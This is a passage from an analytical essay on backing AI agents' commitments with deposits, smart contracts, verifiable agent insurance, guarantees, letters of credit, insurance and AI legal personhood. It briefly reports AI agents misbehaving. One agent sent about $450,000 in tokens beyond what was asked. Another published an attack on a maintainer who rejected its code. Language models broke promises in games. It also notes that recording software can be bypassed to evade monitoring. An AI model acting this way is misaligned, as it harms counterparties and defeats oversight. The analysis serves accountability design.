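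In an escrow, a neutral third party such as a bank holds money and releases it on terms both sides have agreed to. A cash bond is money the promisor forfeits if it breaks its promise. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, can hold either kind of deposit and pay it out when the conditions in its code are met. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives an example in which one AI agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and releases the money. The arrangement works without either agent having to trust the other, even though neither can be sued.

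A deposit improves both q and W compared with an ordinary claim. The supplier knows exactly which money it can claim, and the company can't spend that money in the meantime or pay it to its parent, as the thinly funded subsidiary could. If the breach is easy to prove, the deposit's holder can pay the supplier without a lawsuit, which brings q close to 1 for the part of the claim the deposit covers.

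Some breaches are hard to prove. A program can check whether $900,000 arrived by 1 March, but someone has to inspect the parts to see whether they match the drawings. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard for hiring AI agents in which an evaluator makes this kind of check. The client deposits the payment, and the evaluator decides whether it goes to the provider or back to the client, so the deposit is only as reliable as the evaluator.

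The money can also come from someone who owes the supplier nothing. For example, the company's owner can post a deposit herself, giving up the protection of limited liability only up to that amount.

### What it costs to raise the cap

Suppose a freight broker has $10,000, and its AI agent promises a manufacturer 40 truckloads at a fixed price over the next three months. If freight rates jump, the broker would gain $60,000 by cancelling and the manufacturer would lose $100,000. Reputation aside, the broker's expected loss from breach is 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000, so the promise is not credible. The broker's owner then puts $100,000 of her own money in escrow, payable to the manufacturer if the trucks don't come. Cancelling would now cost her more than the broker would gain, so the broker keeps its promise.

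She gets the money back if the broker performs, so the promise costs her only what the money could have earned elsewhere. If it could have earned 8% a year, setting aside $100,000 for three months costs her $2,000. The manufacturer might well pay a slightly higher price to cover that.

The deposit raises the cap from $10,000 to $110,000 but does not remove it. If rates rose far enough, cancelling would gain the broker $150,000 and cost the manufacturer $250,000. The expected loss from breach would be only $108,000, so the owner would cancel and forfeit the deposit.

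The table applies the same reasoning to the small company's order for parts. It assumes that the company's only owner posts the deposit for three months and decides whether to breach, that the escrow is certain to pay, and that the supplier can still sue the company for the rest of its $500,000.

| Owner's deposit | Cost of the deposit | Expected loss from breach | Does breach pay? | Most the supplier could collect |
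|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | Yes | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $200,000 | Yes | $200,000 |
| $250,000 | $5,000 | $350,000 | No | $350,000 |
| $400,000 | $8,000 | $500,000 | No | $500,000 |

Any deposit above $200,000 from the owner deters breach, but covering the supplier's whole loss takes $400,000. Either deposit costs little compared with a $500,000 loss, if the owner has the money. If the company posts its own $100,000 instead, its expected loss from breach rises only from $100,000 to $120,000, because the supplier could already claim that money.

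An AI agent acting for itself would have the same difficulty as a poor owner. Xu accepts that agents start with no assets and so could not offer ordinary collateral. Xu proposes that they stake their reputation scores instead, but damaging an agent's score would not compensate the supplier.

### If the company goes bankrupt

A deposit matters most when the company fails, which is also when its other creditors will want the money. If the owner funded the escrow directly from her own savings, the company never owned the deposit and its creditors generally have no claim to it. If she goes bankrupt, her own creditors could still try to claim it.

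A deposit from the company's own funds is more exposed to the company's bankruptcy. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing automatically stops creditors from collecting from the company's property. The company may still have an interest in the deposit, so the supplier might have to wait for the court's permission to take it. But if the supplier has a valid security interest, its claim on the deposit comes before those of the other creditors.

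Suppose the company has $100,000 and has deposited $60,000 of it for the supplier. It owes the supplier $500,000 and other creditors another $500,000. Without the deposit, the supplier would get half of everything, or $50,000. With it, the supplier gets the $60,000 plus a share of the other $40,000, for a total of about $79,000. The extra $29,000 comes from the other creditors.

A bankruptcy trustee can also undo some transfers that an insolvent company made in the 90 days before filing, or in the year before if the recipient was an insider such as a director. The rule prevents a failing company from favouring one creditor by paying or securing an old debt. A deposit the company makes when it places the order, in return for the supplier's new commitment, is usually safe, but one it adds two months later because the supplier has become nervous may not be. Even if a smart contract pays the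 supplier within seconds of a default, the trustee could still sue to get the money back.

### Verifiable agent insurance

The most detailed test of deposits for AI agents is *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University. They built a system that pays an agent's user when the agent breaks a registered rule. The money comes from the agent's provider, the company that develops and runs it, rather than from an insurer.

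The provider first registers a promise, for example that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a certain list. The provider then sets a payout for each proven violation and deposits a reserve in a smart contract. In the researchers' example, the payout is 0.1 ether and the reserve starts at 1 ether. The contract stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so the provider can't change them later without being noticed.

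While the agent works, the provider's software records each tool call, such as sending an email or making a payment. After every entry, it signs a hash of the record so far and sends the signed hash to the user. It also posts hashes to the blockchain at intervals. The provider keeps the record itself, which may contain private data, but an altered record would no longer match the hashes.

A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and posts a bond. The smart contract sets aside one payout. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the hashes and runs the rule on it. If the verifier finds a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the payout returns to the reserve and the provider keeps the bond. The user also receives the payout and the bond if the provider sends no record or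 an altered one. Cheong and colleagues wanted to shift the burden of proof where the defendant controls the evidence, and this default does so automatically.

The system's blockchain fees are less than a cent per session. The researchers tested how well it detects violations on three sets of tasks. They first used the records that agents normally produce, then added structured records of matters such as the user's permission, which are often hard to find in the conversation.

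| Tasks | Runs with violations | Detected with ordinary records | Detected with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads) | 427 | 93.4% | Not retested |
| τ³-bench (airline and retail customer service) | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The customer service runs are probably closest to an agent that deals with outsiders, and the system missed more than four in five violations in those runs with ordinary records. Since the smart contract pays only for violations that the verifier can detect, the detection rate limits q. With a $10,000 payout, the provider would expect to lose at most about $1,800 per customer service violation with ordinary records, or $6,000 with structured records. These rates are approximate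 because language models labelled the violations in the last two sets of tasks. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 27 of 30 customer service runs and 24 of 30 office runs.

The system also flagged 6.7% of runs that contained no violation, or 7.4% with structured records. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The system flagged the email because her address was not on the approved list. If the payout were $10,000 and users claimed on every false alarm, a 7.4% rate would cost the provider an average of $740 per run without a violation. Providers would probably offer smaller payouts, which would weaken their promises.

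### Rules that a program can check

Verifiable agent insurance works only for rules that a program can apply to the record. A program can apply "never send money to account 183509", but not "never send money to people I don't like". The researchers wrote five kinds of rule, covering permission for destructive actions, the scope of the agent's work, payments, recipients of data, and the number or size of actions.

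Hua and colleagues considered how these rules would have applied to nine real incidents. In one, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A registered payment limit could have covered that, because the program would only have had to compare the transfer with the limit. In another, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and no rule in the system could determine whether the article was defamatory.

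The supplier would need a different version of the system, because all five kinds of rule limit what an agent does, whereas the supplier is worried that the buyer won't pay. The provider would also have to register the supplier as the person entitled to claim, since the tested version pays the agent's own user.

Hua and colleagues assume that the blockchain works, that the verifier is honest and prompt, and that the agent can't alter or bypass the recording software. They also assume that the provider has installed that software correctly everywhere the agent can act. This assumption is the most doubtful, because the provider loses money whenever the software records a violation. A provider could avoid claims about payments made through one tool by leaving it unconnected to the software, and the hashes would still match.

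### One reserve for many users

A reserve of 1 ether covers only ten payouts of 0.1 ether. If one flaw made an agent break its promise to 1,000 users, the first ten to file would be paid. The other 990 would wait until someone added funds, which nobody has to do. The firm with 1,000 agents and $5 million had the same problem, and moving its money into a smart contract would not solve it.

Separate deposits would solve the problem, but the firm would have to lock up $50 million to back all 1,000 of its $50,000 promises. That would cost $4 million a year, and the firm has only a tenth of the $50 million.

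Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, instead limits the total penalties on all of an agent's open contracts. The limit rises with the agent's scores on tests of how reliably it follows constraints, resists false information and responds to ethical pressure. This would stop an agent from making unlimited promises, but because the limit depends on test scores rather than money, a high-scoring agent could still owe far more than its principal has. Tying the limit to the reserve would protect customers better. With 1 ether in reserve, the provider could then have only ten sessions open to claims at once.

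Hua and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could also empty the reserve. If it knows how to trigger a violation, it could do so in its own sessions and claim the payouts before real users file. Users can check the reserve before they start, but the money may be gone by the time they need it. The researchers reply that everyone could see the empty reserve, so this would work only once and the provider would lose its reputation. Losing its reputation is a weak deterrent if the provider can reopen under another name.

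### When a larger stake adds to temptation

In Gatta and colleagues' model of an agent that can cheat and start again, the agent also posts a stake in proportion to the money it handles and loses the stake if it cheats. In one of their simulations, the agent could steal 70% of that money or earn a 6% fee by working honestly. At every level of reputation, a stake of 30% or less of the money was enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating. The stake could be smaller than the possible theft because an agent that cheated also lost future business.

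A larger stake can make cheating more tempting, because an honest agent must keep the money locked up for as long as it trades. Suppose each staked dollar costs an agent 5 cents per period, perhaps because it borrows at a high rate, and the agent discounts future income by 2.5% per period. An agent that cheats loses the dollar once, but one that stays honest pays 5 cents every period, which adds up to $2 in today's money. This happens only to agents that handle much more money than a newcomer, because an agent that cheats and starts again has to post stakes too.

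In the simplified version of the model, where reputation changes very slowly, this extra temptation never makes an honest agent cheat. This result assumes that the agent's fee always exceeds the cost of its stake. If the fee were 6% of the money handled, and the agent had to stake 65% of that money at a cost of 10% of the stake per period, the stake would cost 6.5% of the money handled and honest work would lose money. Gatta and colleagues suggest that larger stakes could then be self-defeating, but leave that case to future research.

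The freight broker's single deposit does not create this temptation, because the broker's owner bears the $2,000 cost whether or not the broker cancels. An operator that posts a new deposit for every order is closer to the model. Paying interest on the deposits would reduce the temptation, which comes from the cost of locking money up. Interest might also improve the service, because the model predicts that honest agents put in less effort as stakes rise and extra business becomes less profitable.

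### When the deposit replaces the claim

The deposits discussed so far add to what a counterparty can collect. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a bond that also limits it. In this design, people affected by an AI agent contribute money for or against letting it run, and a formula gives more weight to the number of contributors than to their wealth. If the agent has enough support, it receives a licence for a limited amount of computing, and the hardware enforces the limit. The company that deploys the agent posts a bond, which it loses if the agent causes harm.

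The deployer's liability is capped at the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits, but has no cap if the agent exceeds them. Chandra and colleagues intend the cap as a reason for deployers to accept the scheme. If the bond is $100,000 and an authorised agent causes $400,000 of harm, the victims bear at least $300,000 of the loss. The bond goes only to victims who had contributed against the agent, so a harmed supplier that had not contributed would get nothing from it.

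Unlimited liability is a serious threat to a rich deployer, but a company with only $10,000 can't lose more than that by leaving the authorised limits. It would have $100,000 at stake if it stayed within them. For such a company, the scheme depends on the hardware, which stops the agent when its licence runs out. The hardware can show which model ran and how much computing it used, but people still have to decide whether the model caused harm, so the design includes a way to challenge their findings.

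The parties to an ordinary contract also have to decide whether a deposit adds to the counterparty's claim or replaces it. Suppose the buyer with $1 million can gain $300,000 by cancelling, and posts $100,000 of its own money as a deposit for the supplier. If the supplier can also sue for the rest of its damages, the buyer's expected loss from breach is $100,000 + 0.8 × $400,000 + $20,000 = $440,000, so it keeps its promise. If the contract makes the deposit the supplier's only remedy, the expected loss falls to $120,000 and the buyer cancels, although it would have kept its promise without a deposit.

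## Can an insurer or guarantor back more than the principal owns?

A deposit works only if someone can spare the money for as long as the promise lasts. A guarantor or insurer can instead promise to pay later, and may not have to lock up any cash. Suppose the purchasing company has only $20,000, and its AI agent has ordered the parts from the supplier. Cancelling would gain the company $300,000 and cost the supplier $500,000, while the company's expected loss from breach is only $36,000. How much would outside backing help?

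### Guarantees from an owner or a parent

If one person owns the company, the supplier can ask her for a personal guarantee. She then owes whatever the company fails to pay, even if it cancelled on purpose. She can claim the money back from the company, but it has only $20,000, so she bears most of the loss. Suppose creditors can reach $400,000 of her own wealth. She and the company then face a combined expected loss from breach of 0.8 × $420,000 + $20,000 = $356,000, up from what the company faced alone, so they keep the promise. If they broke it anyway, the supplier could still be $80,000 short.

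The guarantee costs her nothing up front, but it is weaker than a deposit because she can spend the money before the supplier needs it. She may also be able to discharge the debt in bankruptcy.

If the company belongs to the group worth $10 billion, the parent can give the guarantee. The expected loss is then $420,000, and the supplier no longer needs a court to pierce the corporate veil. The group has in effect given up limited liability for that one order. A parent that set up the subsidiary to limit its losses may refuse, but then the supplier at least learns of the risk before it buys any materials.

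A guarantor can usually raise the company's own defences, so if the company isn't bound by the contract because its AI agent lacked authority, the guarantor probably won't be liable either. American law generally requires a guarantee to be in writing and signed. A message in which the subsidiary's agent says that the parent will pay is unlikely to bind the parent unless the parent authorised the agent to sign for it.

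### Surety bonds

A surety is a company, often an insurer, that guarantees someone else's performance for a fee. Builders commonly have to provide surety bonds before starting work on public projects. If the purchasing company defaulted, deliberately or not, the surety would pay the supplier up to the amount of the bond and then demand repayment from the company. Because a surety expects to be repaid, it examines an applicant's accounts and record much as a lender would.

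The company with $20,000 would look like a very poor risk. If it cancelled, the surety would pay $500,000, recover at most $20,000 and lose at least $480,000. The company would still do better to cancel, because the bond does not increase what it can lose. If there were a 30% chance that the market would weaken enough to make cancelling worthwhile, the surety would have to charge at least $144,000 to break even.

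The surety would therefore want the owner or parent to promise repayment as well. With the parent's promise, the expected loss from breach rises to $420,000, default becomes unlikely, and the surety might charge only 2% of the bond, or $10,000. The supplier could ask the parent for a guarantee directly, but it may know nothing about the parent. With a bond, the surety checks the parent and pays even if the parent fails too.

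### Letters of credit

A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the supplier presents certain documents, such as an unpaid invoice and a signed statement that the buyer has defaulted. The bank then collects from its customer, the buyer, and bears the loss only if the buyer can't repay. It doesn't matter to the bank whether the buyer defaulted on purpose.

The bank must also pay if the buyer disputes the debt. Under New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, the bank's obligations to the supplier don't depend on the contract between the supplier and the buyer. LexisNexis' *Letter Of Credit Law* (2019) explains that the bank deals in documents rather than the facts of the transaction. A bank cannot easily judge whether parts match a drawing, and the supplier would gain little from a promise that the buyer could suspend by disputing the debt. The main exception is fraud.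 In 1941 a New York court let a buyer try to stop payment to a seller who had allegedly shipped rubbish instead of the goods.

This independence is especially useful when an AI agent places the order. The buyer may argue that its agent lacked authority or was tricked, but the bank ordinarily still has to pay if the documents are in order. This raises the chance of enforcement, q, from 80% to nearly 100%. The bank also can't avoid paying by using the kind of general liability cap that AI developers use, because under the Code such a clause is not enough to change the bank's basic obligations.

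The buyer takes on a new risk in return. If the supplier demands payment without good reason, the buyer must sue to get its money back, and can collect only what the supplier has.

### Liability insurance

Liability insurance pays claims outsiders bring against the policyholder, up to a limit. The insurer bears the final loss, apart from any deductible, and recovers its costs from all its customers' premiums. It generally will not pay for harm the policyholder causes on purpose. If it did, the purchasing company could cancel the order, keep the $300,000 gain and leave the insurer to pay the claim. Many liability policies also exclude debts the policyholder owes only because of a contract.

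Insurance may still help if the agent makes a mistake. Suppose it garbles a drawing, the supplier makes $500,000 of useless parts, and the company is liable. A policy with a $1 million limit and a $10,000 deductible might pay $490,000, and the company could pay the remaining $10,000. The same policy pays nothing if the company cancels the order because prices have fallen.

The table shows what happens if the company cancels on purpose. It assumes that the surety, the bank and the parent can all pay.

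| Backing | Expected loss from breach (company and owners) | Does breach pay? | Most the supplier could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36,000 | Yes | $20,000 |
| Owner's guarantee | $356,000 | No | $420,000 |
| Parent's guarantee | $420,000 | No | $500,000 |
| Surety bond, only the company repays the surety | $36,000 | Yes | $500,000 |
| Surety bond, the parent also repays | $420,000 | No | $500,000 |
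| Letter of credit, the parent repays the bank | $520,000 | No | $500,000 |
| Liability insurance | $36,000 | Yes | $20,000 |

A surety can compensate the supplier without deterring the company, unless whoever controls the company also has to repay the surety.

### Insurance for AI agents

The German insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and more companies began to offer AI-specific insurance in 2025 and 2026. Armilla AI (2026), a specialist firm that issues policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised the maximum cover to $25 million per organisation in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence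 Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC claims to offer cover of up to $50 million, backed by other insurers.

Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes another option for smaller companies, a policy that the insurer Cowbell will sell from 1 January 2027. It applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or is manipulated, among other events.

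None of these companies advertises cover for a policyholder that refuses to keep its agent's promise. Armilla lists cover for claims over AI agents' wrong decisions and improper tool use, and over financial losses that outsiders suffer when a model makes errors or performs badly. Cowbell covers the policyholder's own financial losses from an agent's unapproved actions, but the outside claims it mentions concern matters such as discrimination, copyright, injury and property damage. Cowbell's list is not exhaustive, and the companies' full policies may cover some contract claims arising from an agent's mistake.

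Other insurers cover losses similar to the supplier's. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), companies can pay extra to extend some policies to an AI system that mistakenly orders too much inventory. Armilla also sells warranties that back a developer's claims about how well its AI software performs. Neither product would pay the supplier if the buyer's agent placed the right order and the buyer's managers cancelled it.

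A poor company has little reason to buy even the cover that exists. Suppose a company has $20,000 in assets and there is a 2% chance that its agent will make a $500,000 mistake. Full cover would cost at least $10,000, the insurer's expected payout, but the company's own expected loss is only $400 because it can lose no more than its assets. Most of the benefit would go to its creditors, so they may have to insist on cover. Some apparently do, since Armilla AI markets its policy to companies whose customers want proof of AI cover before they sign a deal.

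### Ordinary policies without AI cover

Many companies have assumed that their ordinary insurance covers AI mistakes because nothing in it says otherwise. Insurers are now starting to exclude these mistakes explicitly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that they remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general liability policies.

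These exclusions hardly affect the supplier, because general liability insurance probably wouldn't have covered its purely financial loss anyway. A wider exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley matters more because it applies to errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from bad professional work. Suppose a design firm with $20,000 in assets and $1 million of this insurance gives a client the wrong measurements, and the client loses $500,000. The client could probably collect nearly all of that if a human employee made the mistake, but could collect only $20,000 if an AI agent made it and the policy contained Berkley's exclusion.

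An AI agent's promise can therefore have weaker backing than a promise from a human employee of the same company. Even without an exclusion, errors and omissions cover generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the policyholder, as the law firm Stewarts points out in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). That may be hard to establish when software acted alone. Newsmax mentions a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to accept a special policy instead.

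It is unclear how far the exclusions will spread. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved over 80% of the requests. These approvals do not show how many policies contain the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Carrier Management, expects insurers to adopt them rapidly but thinks some will charge more for AI risks instead of refusing them.

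### Purchases that a card company stands behind

A credit card already raises the cap on small commitments. Once the card issuer approves a payment, the shop normally gets its money even if the customer never pays the bill. The shop can still lose the money if the customer successfully disputes the charge, for example because her AI agent bought the wrong thing.

In April 2026, American Express announced that it plans to bear some of that cost by protecting cardholders whose agents make mistakes. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says the agent must be registered and must send the company a record of the instructions the customer approved. If the purchase departs from those instructions and the customer can't return it, American Express would cover the full price and other reasonable charges. Musat (2026), in *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit*, adds that merchants would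 not have to refund the payment when the agent made the mistake.

If the woman whose agent ordered $50,000 of furniture that she could not return had approved that sum for oak and the agent bought pine, American Express could owe her the whole $50,000. OpenAI would owe her at most $240. If she had asked only for something "really nice", her claim against American Express might fail, because its terms warn that subjective instructions may not qualify.

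The protection was not yet working in October 2026. American Express says it will offer it "in the future", and ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the company's system for recording instructions had no live integrations. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that without such a record, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. OpenAI and Anthropic make customers responsible for what their agents buy.

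A card is also of limited use for the supplier's order. Few small companies have a $900,000 credit limit, and the supplier needs to know in January that the money will be available in March. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* treats it as an open question who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistaken business payment.

### Does backing make companies careless?

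People take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company could pay a person $4,000 to check its agent's orders, cutting the chance of a $500,000 mistake from 2% to 1%. A rich, uninsured company would pay for the check, because it would save $5,000 on average. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would save nothing by checking.

The company with $20,000 wouldn't pay for the check even without insurance, because the check would reduce its expected loss by only $200. Insurance therefore can't cause it to skip the check, and may even make it more careful. If the insurer cut the premium by $5,000 for companies that check their agents' orders, the check would be worth paying for.

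Insurers do try to influence their customers this way. Armilla tests a client's AI models before it offers cover, and won't cover some uses, including medical diagnosis. AIUC works with large insurers to cover companies that meet its safety standards, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025).

It is less clear how well insurers can judge the risk. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says that agents behave unpredictably and leave few records of what they did. An insurer that cannot reconstruct past mistakes will struggle to price the risk of future ones. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, from August 2026, likewise found that insurers had little claims history to work from. It also reported talk of excluding costly decisions by agents that were working as designed. That exclusion could leave a serious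 gap for a counterparty, since an agent can make a terrible bargain without malfunctioning.

### When one flaw produces a thousand claims

An insurer can pay more than any one customer owns because its customers rarely all have accidents at once. That is less certain when the customers use AI models, because thousands of companies may rely on the same one.

Suppose an insurer with $100 million sells 1,000 companies $500,000 of cover each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, which it could easily pay. But if a single flaw makes all the companies fail together, the claims total $500 million and each company gets only $100,000. Paying those claims in full would take another $400 million. If investors wanted 5% a year for putting up that money, their return would add $20,000 to the price of each policy, on top of the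 $5,000 that claims cost on average.

Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers therefore exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers. A company with such a policy could have no cover for the event that leaves it unable to pay its own counterparties.

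Policy limits create a similar problem within a single firm. If the firm with $5 million and 1,000 agents bought Armilla's maximum cover of $25 million, and the policy applied, each customer could get $30,000 after a shared failure instead of $5,000, but would still be $20,000 short. A policy may also provide less than its full limit for an AI claim. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 available.

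The insurer may fail too. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell will sell its AI policy on a non-admitted basis. This generally means that the state funds that protect policyholders when an insurer collapses would not pay. Banks, sureties and parent companies can also run out of money, though a supplier owed $500,000 would usually much rather depend on one of them than on a company with $20,000.

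## Would legal personhood for AI agents raise the cap or lower it?

In ancient Rome, an enslaved person could trade with a fund called the peculium. Any law that allows such trade has to settle whether a creditor can claim only the fund or also the rest of the owner's property. If the fund holds $50,000 and the owner has $2 million, a creditor limited to the fund can recover at most $50,000.

Lawmakers would face the same choice if they gave AI agents legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in their own names. A guarantor or insurer adds its money to the principal's, but a new legal person might replace the principal as the debtor, which could leave the counterparty with more to claim or much less.

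### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

The A-corp is designed for cases where a court would struggle to work out which program made a promise. An AI agent may start seventeen copies of itself for one job, consult models from other companies, and shut most of the copies down when the job is done. If a promise is then broken, the A-corp owes the debt whichever program made it.

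When someone creates an A-corp, an AI manager receives a private cryptographic key, a secret number for signing messages. Only a holder of the private key can produce the signature, but others can check it against a matching public key in a national registry. An act is legally the A-corp's if, and only if, it has a valid signature. The manager can also issue tokens that give other programs narrower powers. In one example, a household's A-corp lets one copy of its agent inspect network settings but not change them, and lets another authorise purchases of up to $100.

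The registry could publish these limits. If an agent is authorized to commit its A-corp to at most $10,000, an order for $900,000 would fail the check, much as a card payment fails when it exceeds the customer's limit. If the order passes, the A-corp can't later claim that one of its programs exceeded its instructions.

This would remove many disputes about authority, which can weaken a promise as much as a lack of money does. Suppose an owner with $2 million had her agent order the parts directly. If a dispute about authority lowered the chance of enforcement to 52%, as it did for the buyer with $1 million, she would break the promise. An A-corp with only $400,000 but an undisputed signature would expect to lose 0.8 × $400,000 + $20,000 = $340,000 if it broke the promise, so it would keep it. The supplier would also expect to recover more from the A-corp, $320,000 instead of $260,000.

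A genuine signature doesn't prove that nobody deceived the agent, since a fraudster can talk an AI manager into signing a bad order. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, if a manager inside the A-corp gives broad powers to a program that misuses them, "the keyholder is out of luck". That is a good rule when the supplier is innocent, but a supplier who deceived the agent should presumably still lose, as under the reasoning in *Quoine*.

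### Something for the agent to lose

Cheong and colleagues doubted that liability could influence an AI agent with nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues think that an A-corp would give it something to lose. An AI system needs resources to pursue any goal, above all computing power, without which it can't run. If those resources belong to the A-corp, a court that takes money from the A-corp makes the goal harder to reach. A competent manager would therefore avoid breaches that cost the A-corp more than it gained from them, and would share its key only with programs whose goals it trusted. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

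The argument assumes only that AI systems act consistently to promote some goal, not that they feel fear or want anything in the human sense. That is still a demanding assumption, and nobody has yet tested it on a working A-corp. The language models that broke so many promises in Shi and colleagues' games were also pursuing a goal, but they faced no penalty. An A-corp would add a penalty, but one no larger than the money it holds.

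### Limited liability for the owners

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for an A-corp's owners. They argue that if an owner could not practically have prevented a harm, making her pay would not prevent it. If she could have prevented it, existing law would often hold her liable anyway, for instance because she ordered the wrongful act or mixed her own money with the A-corp's. They also want people to use A-corps, and limited liability would encourage that.

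They hold this view tentatively and, if experience showed that owners were escaping liability too easily, would accept wider veil piercing, broader liability for the acts of AI "employees" or, at the extreme, unlimited liability.

The argument about prevention suits accidents better than promises. An owner may have no way of knowing that her agents will connect to a defence contractor's network, as happens in the paper's opening story. But she does decide how much money to put into the A-corp and how much to take out, which largely determines whether its promises are credible. The argument about inducement also weakens over time, because Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to deal with the public through A-corps, and people don't need an incentive to use a structure the law requires.

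Still, limited liability may harm an A-corp's suppliers less than its accident victims, because suppliers can refuse to deal with an A-corp that has too little money, provided they can see how much it has. The proposed registry would record owners, public keys and perhaps permissions, but suppliers would also need an up-to-date figure for net assets.

The supplier also could not count on a court to make up a shortfall. Arbel and colleagues include inadequate capital among the grounds for piercing the veil, but Fuld refused in *Walkovsky* to hold Carlton liable on that ground alone.

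### $2 million, $50,000 or $5 million

Suppose creditors can reach all of the earlier owner's $2 million. If she deploys an AI agent in her own name, a counterparty with a large enough claim can pursue the full $2 million. If she puts $50,000 into an A-corp and the agent trades through that, the counterparty can pursue only the $50,000. But if the A-corp's assets grow to $5 million, the counterparty can pursue all of that, which is more than it could have pursued from her directly.

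The table applies the breach test to the usual order for parts and to a larger order, where the gain from breach is $2 million and damages are $4 million. Both orders have the same q and R.

| Who owes the money | Reachable assets | Expected loss, smaller order | Promise kept? | Expected loss, larger order | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, directly | $2 million | $420,000 | Yes | $1.62 million | No |
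| New A-corp | $50,000 | $60,000 | No | $60,000 | No |
| Successful A-corp | $5 million | $420,000 | Yes | $3.22 million | Yes |
| Successful A-corp after a $4.9 million dividend | $100,000 | $100,000 | No | $100,000 | No |

The cap falls on the day she moves the agent into the A-corp, and may take years to recover. If the A-corp earns $100,000 a year and she takes nothing out, it needs three years to reach the $350,000 at which its promise on the smaller order becomes credible, and she may not wait that long. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner might take out all the money as dividends and close the A-corp, especially if its AI manager wanted to spend the money on its own goals. But they add that if the A-corp was doing well, the owner might prefer to pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets as it liked.

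The comparison with direct deployment makes the A-corp look worse than it is for owners who would limit their liability anyway. Someone who wants to risk only $50,000 can already have her agent trade through an ordinary company, so an A-corp would leave her cap unchanged and settle the question of authority. The cap would fall mainly for people who now use AI agents in their own names, a large group if the law made A-corps compulsory.

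An owner with many agents could lower the cap further by giving each agent its own A-corp. If the firm with $5 million and 1,000 agents had divided its money equally among 1,000 A-corps, each would have held $5,000. If ten agents then broke their promises, each of the ten customers would get $5,000 of the $50,000 that customer was owed, even though the other 990 A-corps held $4.95 million.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that A-corps would multiply like this, because each would cost money to register and fund, and because splitting a business makes it harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. However, William Carlton allegedly ran twenty taxis through ten companies. AI managers would also make many small companies easier to run, so the main limit on their number would probably have to be the cost of funding each one, and the law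 determines how high that cost is.

### Agents that nobody owns

For some AI agents, personhood could only raise the cap, because there is no principal to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then breaks a promise or causes harm, the victim has nobody to claim against.

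"A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society attaches to something because doing so is useful. The paper requires the bundle to be "addressable", meaning that others must be able to identify the person, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. A human has a body and official documents, a company has a registration, and an AI agent might have a registration or a cryptographic address. The rights and responsibilities can also be granted separately, so an AI system could make contracts and suffer penalties without having a vote, and without anyone first deciding whether it is conscious.

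Leibo and colleagues model such a system on maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself because its owner may be in another country or hidden behind several companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if nobody comes forward to satisfy the claim, sell it to pay the judgment. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

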